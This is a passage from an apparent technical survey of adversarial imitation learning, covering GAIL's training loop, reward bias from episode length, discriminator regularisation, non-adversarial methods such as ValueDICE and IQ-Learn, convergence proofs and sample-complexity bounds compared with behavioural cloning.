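Yang and colleagues think the gap matters in most real tasks, and mention robotic hands with redundant joints, where countless combinations of forces produce the same change of pose. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) disagree in *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration*. They argue that a deterministic robot's equations of motion determine the joint forces once the positions, velocities and accelerations are known, so only one action can explain each feasible transition. They extend the result to environments with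 a bounded amount of randomness. Both papers rely on the condition that the action is unique, but they differ over how often it holds. Cheng and colleagues' argument looks right for a simulated robot whose full state is recorded and whose actions are its joint forces. It doesn't obviously help with a video of a hand, which is the kind of data that makes people want to learn without actions.

### What the equivalence assumes

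The theorem describes an ideal calculation in which the expert's occupancy measure is known, the cost can be any table, and both the best cost and the best policy for it have been found. It also assumes that the set of learner behaviours is convex. The full set of occupancy measures is convex, but a neural network with a fixed architecture may not be able to produce all of them, and those it can produce may not form a convex set. Swamy and colleagues therefore claim only that min and max can be exchanged for certain representations of the policy, such as mixtures.

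An imperfect discriminator can underestimate the divergence but not overestimate it, because the divergence comes from the maximum score over $D$. In the two-state world, a discriminator that outputs one half everywhere scores −13.86 whatever the learner does, which is also the score of a perfect match. A low score is therefore evidence of a good copy only if the discriminator is good. Actual training alternates between partial updates of the discriminator and the policy, so it never uses the exact divergence.

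The proof needs the entropy bonus, but the bonus moves the learned policy away from the expert's. In the two-state world, minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence minus $\lambda H(\pi)$ with $\lambda = 0.1$ gives a learner that leaves $s_0$ with probability 0.475 instead of 0.5, because staying there longer increases its entropy. It also leaves $s_1$ about 0.2% of the time, which the expert never does. At $\lambda = 0.001$, the shift in $s_0$ is about 0.0003 and the shift in $s_1$ is negligible.

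Ho and Ermon set $\lambda$ to zero on every task except Reacher, in which a simulated arm moves to a target. With four demonstrations on Reacher, setting $\lambda = 0.001$ improved the average score from −67 to −32, while behavioural cloning scored −11 and the expert −4. With $\lambda = 0$, the expert is still the only minimiser of the Jensen-Shannon objective, so minimising it still matches the expert's occupancy measure. But the part of the theorem about running reinforcement learning on the final cost no longer holds, for the reason Xiao and colleagues gave.

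Finite data causes more trouble than any of this. Suppose we record one episode of the two-state expert. Half the time it will begin with "go", and the record will then contain 1 discounted visit to "go" and 9 to staying in $s_1$. A learner that always chooses "go" matches this record perfectly, and the discriminator outputs one half on everything in it. In a large environment, almost every entry of the recorded table is zero, so exact matching would prevent the learner from doing anything the expert happened not to do in the recording. Ho and Ermon's smallest dataset for a simulated humanoid had 80 trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each, or about 4,000 pairs in a space with 376 state dimensions and 17 action dimensions.

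An unrestricted classifier would be useless on data like that. The learner never hits a recorded point exactly, so the classifier could output 0 on the recorded pairs and 1 on everything the learner does. Every action the learner tries would then have the same cost, $\log 1 = 0$. GAIL is workable because its discriminator is a neural network of limited size, which has to give similar outputs for similar inputs and so assigns a lower cost to pairs closer to the recorded ones. But the theorem derives exact matching from unrestricted costs. With a limited network, GAIL is closer to apprenticeship learning with a large, learned class of costs, and the quality of the imitation depends on which differences the network can detect.

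## How is the objective optimised in practice?

Ho and Ermon turned the matching problem into a three-step training loop with two neural networks, a policy and a discriminator.

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
2. Take one gradient step on the discriminator's weights, in the direction that raises the average of $\log D$ over the learner's pairs plus the average of $\log(1-D)$ over the expert's.
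3. Treat $\log D$ as the cost of each pair, and take one step on the policy's weights that lowers the learner's expected cost.

The second step is ordinary supervised learning, but the third needs reinforcement learning.

### Why the policy needs reinforcement learning

The loop resembles a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that a classifier can't tell from real ones. A generated image is a differentiable function of the generator's weights, so the chain rule gives the effect of each weight on the classifier's output. In imitation learning, the learner can't apply the chain rule through the environment, because the discriminator scores states that a simulator or the physical world produced. The learner observes only which state came next, not how that state would have changed under a slightly different action. Discrete actions can't be varied slightly,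 so for them the derivative isn't even defined.

The policy gradient gets around this by using only the derivatives of the policy's own probabilities:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\log D] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, $D$ is held fixed, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The learner estimates $Q$ from its recorded trajectories. Actions that led to low costs become more probable.

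When the two-state learner leaves $s_0$ with probability $p = 0.9$, the optimal discriminator assigns a cost of −2.23 to staying in $s_0$ and −0.65 to each of the other two state-action pairs. The total discounted cost, which includes all later steps, is −8.25 after staying in $s_0$ and −6.52 after leaving, a difference of 1.73. The learner makes 1.10 discounted visits to $s_0$, so the slope of its expected cost in $p$ is $1.10 \times 1.73 = 1.90$. Because the slope is positive, the learner should lower $p$, which moves it towards the expert's value of 0.5.

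But these fixed costs are a useful guide only near the policy that produced them. If the learner minimised them completely, the best policy would be to stay in $s_0$ for ever, at a total cost of −22.3. That policy is further from the expert than the one the learner started with. The next discriminator would then assign an extremely low cost to everything except staying in $s_0$, and the learner would move away from $s_0$ again.

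Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits the average KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities over the sampled states. They say they chose it because the gradient estimate is noisy, but the limit also helps with the swinging. The next section covers theorems on whether the alternation converges.

### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to humanoid locomotion. They trained each expert with TRPO on the task's true cost and recorded trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each. The table gives some of the scores (higher is better).

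| Task | Trajectories | Random actions | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −282 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Walker | 4 | 1 | 32 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | −70 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 123 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −43.2 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −43.2 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

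GAIL reached at least 70% of expert performance in almost every setting. On Humanoid it matched the expert with every dataset size, while behavioural cloning stayed below 60%. Reacher was the exception, as GAIL did worse than random actions there with four trajectories and no entropy bonus. At 18 trajectories, behavioural cloning was still ahead of GAIL.

Two details weaken the comparison with cloning. Outside the four simplest tasks, each score averages 50 episodes of a single trained policy, so the table doesn't show how much results varied between training runs. The recordings were also deliberately sparse. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) reproduce the set-up by keeping only every twentieth step of each expert trajectory. They explain that this makes the task harder, and that cloning is competitive with GAIL when given full trajectories. In *Rethinking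 ValueDice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that cloning with weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights, nearly matches the expert after training on one complete trajectory. They attribute this to the benchmarks' deterministic transitions and small variation in starting states, which keep cloning errors from compounding.

GAIL needed few demonstrations but many interactions with the environment. Training on Humanoid took 1,500 rounds of 50,000 state-action pairs, or 75 million pairs, whereas the smallest expert dataset had about 4,000. Most of the other locomotion tasks took 25 million. GAIL did not need a reward function, but it required an amount of interaction comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts from the true cost function.

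### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

The theory assumes that every occupancy measure has the same total, $1/(1-\gamma)$. Real tasks end when, for example, a robot falls over or reaches its goal, and implementations normally give zero reward after that, so the learner can change its return by changing how long the episode lasts.

GAIL's reward, $-\log D$, is never negative, so the learner can gain by prolonging an episode. Kostrikov and colleagues show this in a three-state task where the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, which ends the episode. Suppose the learner goes back to state 1 once before finishing. The optimal discriminator gives a reward of 0.69 for moving from 1 to 2, 1.10 for reaching the goal and 0 for going back. Going back lets the learner collect the reward for moving from 1 to 2 again. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's route therefore has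 a return of 1.78, while the detour has a return of 2.44. Looping between states 1 and 2 for ever would return 34.8.

The reward $\log(1-D)$ has the opposite fault. It is always negative, so the learner does best by ending the episode quickly. The AIRL reward, $\log(1-D) - \log D$, can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily identifies the learner's behaviour, so most rewards are negative. The learner may then end episodes early before it has learned anything about the expert.

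A reward of constant sign can also make a method look better than it is. On Hopper, where falling over ends the episode, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with one that always outputs one half. The learner saw no demonstrations, yet it scored around 1,000, which is about a third of the expert's score and higher than behavioural cloning's.

Their remedy is to move the agent into an absorbing state, which it never leaves, when an episode finishes. An extra input marks this state, and the discriminator learns a reward for it too. In the three-state task, this restores the fixed total of 100 discounted visits. When we recompute the optimal discriminator for the learner that makes one detour, the expert's route earns 70.0, the detour 69.0 and the endless loop 20.5, so the reward now favours the expert's route. Without the absorbing state, GAIL's reward failed completely with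 600 human demonstrations on two simulated robot-arm tasks where speed mattered, while their algorithm learned both tasks.

### Discriminators that are too good

As explained in the previous section, a discriminator that perfectly separates the learner from the expert gives every action the same cost. A network that has memorised a small set of demonstrations can separate the two perfectly even when the learner behaves sensibly.

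The usual remedies stop $D$ from changing too sharply between similar inputs. A gradient penalty adds a term to the discriminator's loss that grows as the gradient of $D$ with respect to its input moves away from a target size, usually 0 or 1. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch its input. Weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, come from ordinary supervised learning.

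In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) compared these and many other choices by training more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks. They varied dozens of settings at random and looked at the best-performing configurations, so their conclusions depend less on one lucky combination than those of most comparisons. Spectral normalisation did best overall, and dropout and weight decay did about as well as gradient penalties. On the four easiest locomotion tasks, agents achieved excellent results without an explicit regulariser.

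The discriminator's learning rate partly explains this. Without a regulariser, the best rate was $10^{-6}$, between 100 and 300 times lower than the policy's. A discriminator that learns this slowly has less opportunity to overfit. If an experiment adds a gradient penalty without changing the learning rate, an improvement could be attributed to the penalty even though a slower discriminator would also have produced it.

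Rescaling the observations often mattered more than the choice of reward function or reinforcement learning algorithm, and it could help or hurt depending on the task. Ho and Ermon had suggested starting from a cloned policy to reduce interaction with the environment, but this helped very little because the discriminator and value estimates start out random and quickly degrade the policy.

The study also supports the diagnosis of reward bias. Without an absorbing state, $-\log D$ did much better than the alternative rewards in the tasks with variable episode lengths, but this advantage disappeared once the absorbing state was added.

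The most worrying result from Orsini and colleagues is that the best reward depended on who gave the demonstrations. The AIRL reward worked best with demonstrations from trained agents, but GAIL's worked best with human ones. Leaving the actions out of the discriminator's input also helped with human demonstrations. The learner may have been unable to match these exactly, because people pause and could end an attempt when they chose, while the learner always had exactly 200 steps. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the Jensen-Shannon divergence works better in this situation because it is bounded, whereas reverse KL can impose an unlimited penalty. They had human data for only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, so the ranking of rewards may not carry over to others. Still, most papers test their methods only on synthetic experts.

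### Reusing old experience

GAIL discards its trajectories after each round. Off-policy reinforcement learning keeps them in a replay buffer and trains a critic, a network that estimates $Q$, on experience from earlier policies. Kostrikov and colleagues combined this approach with their absorbing states in Discriminator-Actor-Critic, and reported that it needed about a tenth as much interaction as GAIL on average. Orsini and colleagues confirmed that off-policy algorithms needed far less interaction than PPO, a successor to TRPO that similarly discards its data.

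Discriminator-Actor-Critic trains both its critic and its discriminator on the replay buffer. Reusing old data is valid for the critic, but it changes the discriminator's objective. In the two-state example, suppose that half the buffer comes from an early learner that always goes, and half from a current learner that already matches the expert. The optimal discriminator then assigns a cost of −1.10 to staying in $s_0$ and −0.67 to the other pairs. The lower cost gives the current learner an incentive to stay more often than the expert does, which would offset the early learner's data. Weighting each old pair by how often the current policy would visit it would correct this. Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out because they are hard to estimate and make the updates noisy, and found that the algorithm worked well without them.

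### Doing without a separate discriminator

Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, found a way to use old data without this distortion. Their algorithm, ValueDICE, starts from a formula for the reverse KL divergence. Writing $d = (1-\gamma)\rho$ for the normalised occupancy measure,

$$-D_{KL}(d_\pi \,\|\, d_E) = \min_x\; \log \mathbb{E}_{d_E}\left[e^{x(s,a)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\left[x(s,a)\right].$$

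The best $x$ is the log ratio $\log(d_\pi/d_E)$, up to a constant, so $x$ does the discriminator's job. The last term is the obstacle, because it needs fresh samples from the learner. ValueDICE replaces $x$ with a difference between successive values of another function:

$$x(s,a) = \nu(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\nu(s',a')\right]$$

Along a trajectory, the amount subtracted at each step cancels the amount added at the next, just as it did for the reward adjustments $\Phi$ in the first section. Only the value of $\nu$ at the start remains, so the last term becomes $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s_0,a_0)]$. One can estimate the whole objective from expert transitions, starting states and the learner's action probabilities. At the optimum, $\nu$ is the discounted sum of future log ratios, so a single network replaces both the discriminator and the critic.

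This removes a component, but the optimisation is still adversarial because the policy maximises the objective that $\nu$ minimises. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) therefore classes ValueDICE as a saddle-point method. *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) adds that the logarithm outside the expectation biases every gradient estimated from a small batch. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson knew of this bias and found its effect negligible on their benchmarks.

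The ValueDICE paper also reported that the method beat cloning with a single trajectory and no interaction. Li and colleagues doubt that distribution matching explains this result. Without interaction, the objective covers only states the expert visited, so it offers no guidance elsewhere. With $\gamma = 0$, which makes the objective ignore the future, ValueDICE could still beat the original cloning baseline, and they prove that the cloned policy is an optimal solution in this case. The original comparison regularised both methods, but its cloned policy also learned how much randomness to add to its actions, which Li and colleagues found clearly hurt its performance. When they kept only some of the steps in the expert's trajectory, ValueDICE performed worse than GAIL and Discriminator-Actor-Critic. These findings make a strong case against the offline result, but they don't affect the algebra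 behind ValueDICE.

IQ-Learn, from Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removes the contest as well, at least when the actions are discrete. It learns one function $Q$, now for rewards instead of costs, and derives everything else from it:

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}, \qquad r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

The policy in the middle is the best one for the reward on the right, once the entropy bonus is included, and $V$ at the starting state is the return it achieves. No separate search for a policy is necessary. The remaining problem is

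$$\max_Q\; \mathbb{E}_{d_E}\left[\phi(r(s,a))\right] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s_0)\right],$$

where the concave function $\phi$ determines the divergence. This is the inference problem of the previous section with its inner minimisation already solved, and it is concave in $Q$. With continuous actions, the sum in $V$ becomes intractable, so IQ-Learn trains a second network to approximate the policy and goes back to alternating updates.

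Garg and colleagues reported a large advantage from one demonstration:

| Task | GAIL | Discriminator-Actor-Critic | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of algorithms in one set-up, and they also recommend considering non-adversarial methods first. But Chirra and colleagues, reviewing later comparisons, describe the results for ValueDICE and IQ-Learn as mixed, with adversarial methods often as good or better. They add that adversarial methods are easier to adapt to demonstrations without actions. The table shows how well IQ-Learn can do with very little data, but it doesn't establish a general ranking.

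### A reward found by search

The search by Chirra and colleagues, which used a language model to recombine reward formulas, tried 200 candidates in three hours on a small version of the video game Space Invaders. With $\ell = \log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$, the winner was

$$r(\ell) = \tfrac12\, \sigma(\ell)\,\left[\tanh(\ell) + 1\right], \qquad \sigma(\ell) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell}}.$$

On that game, the new reward improved the return by 12.5% over GAIL's, the best of the existing rewards. It stays between 0 and 1 and falls quickly for behaviour the expert rarely shows. At $\ell = -2$, a level Chirra and colleagues associate with nearly random behaviour, GAIL's reward is still 18% of its value for a perfect match, while the new reward is under 1% of its own. They think this difference gives the learner a less noisy signal, and the learner's action probabilities did become more concentrated during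 training.

The gain from the new reward depends on the discriminator's regulariser. Over three small games, where 1 is expert performance, the new reward scored 0.80 against GAIL's 0.32 with spectral normalisation, and 0.85 against 0.73 with a gradient penalty. It scored lower than GAIL's with no regulariser (0.80 against 0.85) and with an entropy bonus on the discriminator's output (0.61 against 0.73). The new reward is therefore an improvement in some set-ups, but changing the regulariser can affect performance more than changing the reward.

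### Robots in 2026

Recent robot controllers keep the basic loop but change the discriminator's input. *ADP* (2026) trains humanoid robots to walk with a discriminator that compares short windows of motion instead of single state-action pairs. Squared errors push the discriminator's output towards 1 on reference windows and −1 on the robot's own, and a gradient penalty is added to the loss. The optimal output is $1 - 2D^*$, so it contains the same information as GAIL's discriminator, rescaled to $[-1, 1]$. The policy step uses PPO, and no gradient passes through the simulator.

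*TAD* (2026) applies the idea to policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions, with a trained teacher as the expert. It uses old data only to train the discriminator, and updates the policy on data from current runs.

*KlaskTron-IL* (2026) tested GAIL on Klask, a table game in which each player moves a peg to hit a ball. The learner played badly even though training looked healthy. The discriminator was right 55–60% of the time, and its loss was about 0.68, close to the 0.693 that guessing gives. Near-chance accuracy can mean either that the learner copies the expert perfectly or that the discriminator is weak, and this discriminator was given only single moments of play. Probing showed that its output depended on the distance between peg and ball. The expert's training reward had included a term for that distance, so the discriminator had recovered one useful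 part of the expert's aims, but not enough to train a good player. Behavioural cloning also fell short of the expert, even with 60 times as many demonstrations.

### Language models

When a language model writes, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or word fragment), and the environment appends that token to the text. The transitions are known exactly, but gradients cannot be backpropagated through the choice of a discrete token, so training again uses reinforcement learning. Adversarial imitation is attractive here because many kinds of good writing have examples but no automatic test of quality.

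*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) uses question-and-answer pairs from experts and does not need a record of their reasoning. A critic learns to tell the experts' answers from the model's, and reinforcement learning trains both the critic and the model to reason before they respond. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) contrasts this with older methods such as TextGAIL, which trains the generator on expert trajectories and so would need complete reasoning traces from a modern expert. It also describes GAD, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one through a discriminator that compares their responses.

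Where a program can check answers, the discriminator can be used mainly to judge style. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) counts the discriminator's score only if a response passes the check, and trains the discriminator only on passing responses. Otherwise it could distinguish the model's responses from people's by detecting wrong answers. The discriminator trains alone for the first 20 steps, which should protect a capable starting model from the damage that Orsini and colleagues saw when cloned policies were trained with random discriminators. A store of older responses keeps the discriminator from forgetting faults that the model has temporarily stopped showing.

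*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) departs further from GAIL. It trains the discriminator with the model's own reasoning as a positive example whenever the final answer agrees with the expert's, and with wrong answers and modified expert reasoning as negative examples. A model that reaches the right answers through reasoning no expert would use can therefore fully satisfy this discriminator, even though its occupancy measure differs from the expert's.

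## When does the training converge, and does it need less data than behavioural cloning?

The training loop produces a good copy of the expert only if the min-max problem has a good solution, the alternating updates find it, and the demonstrations describe the expert well enough. Proofs about one of these conditions often assume the other two.

### Averaging policies

The minimax argument in the equivalence proof already shows that a solution exists. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses Sion's theorem, which guarantees a saddle point when the policy and reward classes are compact and convex.

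The equivalence proof relies on convexity under averaging of occupancy measures, and averaging action probabilities gives a different result. For example, if one two-state learner never leaves $s_0$ and another leaves at once, averaging their action probabilities gives a learner that leaves with probability 1/2, like the expert, and makes 8.182 discounted visits to $s_1$. Averaging their occupancy measures gives only 4.5 visits, the same as a learner that leaves with probability 1/11. The return is therefore nonlinear in the policy's action probabilities, and a neural network adds more nonlinearity, so gradient steps can stall at a point that is not the best one. Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, note that earlier work on general problems had proved convergence only to a stationary point, where the gradient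 is zero.

One can still average occupancy measures without computing them. A mixed policy picks one of several policies at random before each episode and follows it to the end, so its occupancy measure is the average of theirs.

### Low regret on both sides

Suppose training runs for $K$ rounds, with policy $\pi_k$ and cost $c_k$ in round $k$. The policy's regret $R_\pi$ is the total cost it incurred minus the total for the best single policy in hindsight. The discriminator tries to maximise the excess cost, and its regret $R_c$ is how far its total falls short of the total for the best single cost function in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret grows more slowly than $K$.

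Low regret on both sides gives an approximate saddle point. Let $\bar\rho$ be the average occupancy measure over the rounds and $\hat\rho_E$ the expert's recorded one, and write $\langle c, \rho\rangle$ for total cost. A derivation in *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) amounts to

$$\max_c \langle c, \bar\rho - \hat\rho_E\rangle \;\le\; \frac1K\sum_k \langle c_k, \rho_E - \hat\rho_E\rangle + \frac{R_\pi + R_c}{K} \;\le\; \max_c |\langle c, \rho_E - \hat\rho_E\rangle| + \frac{R_\pi + R_c}{K}.$$

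The first step uses both regrets and the fact that the expert is one of the policies in the hindsight comparison. The second step holds because the class of costs is convex, so it contains the average of the $c_k$. If both regrets grow like $\sqrt K$, the last term shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$. The other term is the error in the recorded demonstrations, which further training can't remove. This error appears again when we compare the learner with the real expert instead of the recorded demonstrations.

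The guarantee covers the mixture of all $K$ policies. A mixture can match the expert's occupancy measure even if none of its policies behaves like the expert, as with the demonstrator in the first section who either went at once or never went. This argument therefore gives no guarantee for an implementation that keeps only its last policy.

The policy's problem is not convex, so it may seem odd that a simple update can have low regret. The explanation is the performance difference lemma:

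$$V(\pi_E) - V(\pi) = \sum_s \rho_E(s) \sum_a \left(\pi_E(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\right) Q_\pi(s,a)$$

Here $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the learner's return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The state weights $\rho_E(s)$ don't depend on the learner, so the learner can treat each state as a separate linear problem. It multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\eta Q_\pi(s,a)}$, for a small step size $\eta$, and rescales. Each step reduces the KL divergence from the expert to the learner by an amount proportional to the current gap in return, up to a small error. The divergence starts at no more than the logarithm of the number of actions and cannot fall below zero, so the gaps cannot stay large for long. This argument holds even if the reward changes every round, because the expert stays the same.

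### What the convergence proofs assume

Cai, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning*, studied linear-quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic in both. A strongly convex regulariser makes the saddle point unique, and they proved that alternating gradient steps converge to it, slowly at first and then at a geometric rate near the solution. The main danger is that an intermediate policy lets the state grow without limit, so the proof requires a stable starting policy and small steps. The proof also requires an upper limit on the ratio of the cost's step size to the policy's, which fits the finding of Orsini and colleagues that discriminators did best with much lower learning rates than policies.

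Guan and colleagues assume finitely many states but allow any transitions between them. They require the objective to be strongly concave in the reward's parameters, which a regulariser can ensure. The error then falls as $1/\sqrt K$ for most of the policy update rules they study, and as $1/K$ for TRPO with a regularised policy objective. But their algorithm trains the discriminator almost to its optimum before each policy step and draws fresh expert data every time, so the proof does not cover GAIL's single discriminator steps or a fixed set of demonstrations.

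Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020) proved a convergence rate of $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ rounds for two-layer networks in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*. The networks have to be so wide that they behave almost like linear functions of their weights, which makes the discriminator's problem nearly concave. The required width grows as $K^6$, so 100 rounds would need about $10^{12}$ hidden units, ignoring constants. The result shows how a network could converge, but we can infer little from it about networks of the size people train.

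The same proof assumes that, at every stage of training, the expert never visits any region vastly more often than the learner does. A robot that can't yet walk spends almost no time in the states a walking expert visits, so the proof doesn't cover the exploration the robot would need to reach them.

### Exploring an unknown environment

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, include exploration in the algorithm. Their method, MB-AIL, keeps every model of the environment that explains the data almost as well as the best one. It then chooses the policy and model that together promise the highest return under the current learned reward. If the promise is false, running the policy produces data that count against the model. With the total reward of an episode scaled to lie between 0 and 1, reaching an error of $\epsilon$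 takes, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{\sigma_E^2 \log|\mathcal R|}{\epsilon^2} \text{ demonstrations} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\sigma^2 d \log|\mathcal P|}{\epsilon^2} \text{ episodes of interaction.}$$

Here $|\mathcal R|$ and $|\mathcal P|$ count the candidate rewards and models, $d$ measures how long the learner can keep making wrong predictions about the environment, and $\sigma_E^2$ and $\sigma^2$ are variances of the return, with $\sigma_E^2$ taken under the expert. Both requirements shrink as the system becomes more predictable. Li and his co-authors also prove that no method can improve on the dependence on $\sigma_E^2/\epsilon^2$. Their lower bound on interaction matches what MB-AIL needs when demonstrations are few, but it decays exponentially as the number of demonstrations grows.

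Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, reduced both requirements to order $1/\epsilon$, even when the expert's policy is stochastic. They add a quadratic penalty on the reward and a KL penalty that pulls the policy towards a reference. These penalties make the objective curved, so near the optimum the loss scales with the square of the estimation error, and sampling errors of order $1/\sqrt N$ lead to losses of order $1/N$.

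However, their bound applies to the gap in the regularised game, with the penalties at fixed strengths. Even a perfect solution of a regularised game can differ from the expert, as with the entropy bonus in the two-state world. So Zhou and colleagues say their result complements the lower bounds for ordinary imitation and doesn't contradict them.

*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) rewards the learner for both imitating the expert and visiting uncertain states, and proves a regret guarantee. The proof doesn't directly cover the version used in the experiments, and the method assumes that seeking novelty helps with the task.

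### What an imitation error costs

Once training has finished, the remaining question is how much return a given imitation error loses. Take rewards between −1 and 1. Let $\epsilon_\rho$ be the sum of absolute differences between the learner's and the expert's normalised occupancy measures. The inner-product formula for the return then gives

$$|V(\pi_E) - V(\pi)| \le \frac{\epsilon_\rho}{1-\gamma}.$$

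For cloning, let $\epsilon_{BC}$ be the sum of absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states the expert visits. In the performance difference lemma, the weights $\rho_E(s)$ sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$ and no $Q_\pi$ exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$ in size, which gives

$$|V(\pi_E) - V(\pi)| \le \frac{\epsilon_{BC}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the number of steps at which the learner can make a mistake, and the other from how much worse a mistake can make the rest of the episode. Together they describe the compounding error of behavioural cloning. Bergerault and colleagues quote both bounds.

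At $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 0.01, the occupancy bound is 1 and the cloning bound is 100, on a scale where returns run from −100 to 100. The actual loss from cloning can be of the same order as its bound. Suppose a driver earns 1 per step on the road and −1 per step in a ditch, and can't get out of the ditch. The expert never leaves the road and earns 100. A learner that swerves off with probability 0.005 at each step has a cloning error of 0.01, because one action's probability is 0.005 too high and the other's is 0.005 too low. It makes 66.9 discounted visits to the road, and its return is 66.2 lower than the expert's. If the car got back on the road after one step, the same cloning error would reduce the return by about 1.

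But only the occupancy error includes the consequences of earlier mistakes, so setting both errors to 0.01 overstates the occupancy bound's advantage. The learner that ends up in the ditch has an occupancy error of 0.67. To reduce that to 0.01, it would have to swerve about once in 20,000 steps instead of once in 200.

### How many demonstrations it takes

The bounds don't give the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given error. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, answered this for a finite set of states $\mathcal S$ and episodes of $T$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. After $N$ demonstrations, the learner can have a chance of about $|\mathcal S|/N$ at each step of meeting a state that none of them covers. It has to guess there, and in the worst case a wrong guess loses all the reward for the rest of the episode. The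 probability that it has gone wrong by step $t$ is about $t|\mathcal S|/N$, and summing over the steps gives a loss of order $|\mathcal S|T^2/N$. Cloning achieves this rate for deterministic experts, and no other method can beat it in the worst case, even one that can query the expert during its own episodes.

A learner that knows the transitions can do better because it can plan a way back. The same paper's algorithm, Mimic-MD, copies the expert in recorded states and matches the expert's visits elsewhere. Its loss is at most of order $|\mathcal S|T^{3/2}/N$. In *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) proved that the exponent 3/2 is the best possible with three or more states. They also treat GAIL as the version of this framework that matches the raw record of visits. The general bound for such matching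 is of order $T\sqrt{|\mathcal S|/N}$, which grows linearly with episode length but shrinks more slowly with data.

The table evaluates the three bounds for $T = 100$ and $|\mathcal S| = 100$, without constants. The largest possible loss is 100.

| Demonstrations | Cloning | Plain matching | Mimic-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

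Cloning does as well as plain matching at $N = |\mathcal S|T^2$ and better with more data. This weakens the argument that GAIL needs less data because its error bound is linear in the horizon. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) attributes GAIL's advantage to matching state-action distributions. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues object that this analysis implicitly assumes known transitions and gives an error that falls only as $1/\sqrt N$, compared with $1/N$ for cloning.

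None of these bounds explains why GAIL can learn to walk from a handful of demonstrations, since the bound for plain matching is vacuous until $N$ exceeds the number of states. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, offer an explanation for tasks where a wrong action leads to a bad state that the agent can't leave, as when a walking robot falls over. Suppose the robot is in a posture that no demonstration covers. Cloning has no data there, but a matching learner can identify the right action from the states that follow, because one action leads back to postures the expert often visits later, while the other leads to the floor, where the expert never is.

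Assuming a deterministic expert, Xu and colleagues prove that matching by total variation distance gives a loss of order $\min\{1, \sqrt{|\mathcal S|/N}\}$ on such tasks, however long the episode. On problems where no state leads to any other, later visits carry no such information, and the loss can again grow in proportion to $T$. The small-sample advantage therefore exists in theory, but it depends on the structure of the task.

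### The case for cloning

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that earlier analyses made cloning look worse than it is. They study cloning with log loss, which maximises the probability of the recorded actions. For a deterministic expert that belongs to the learner's policy class $\Pi$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\pi_E) - V(\pi) \le \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N},$$

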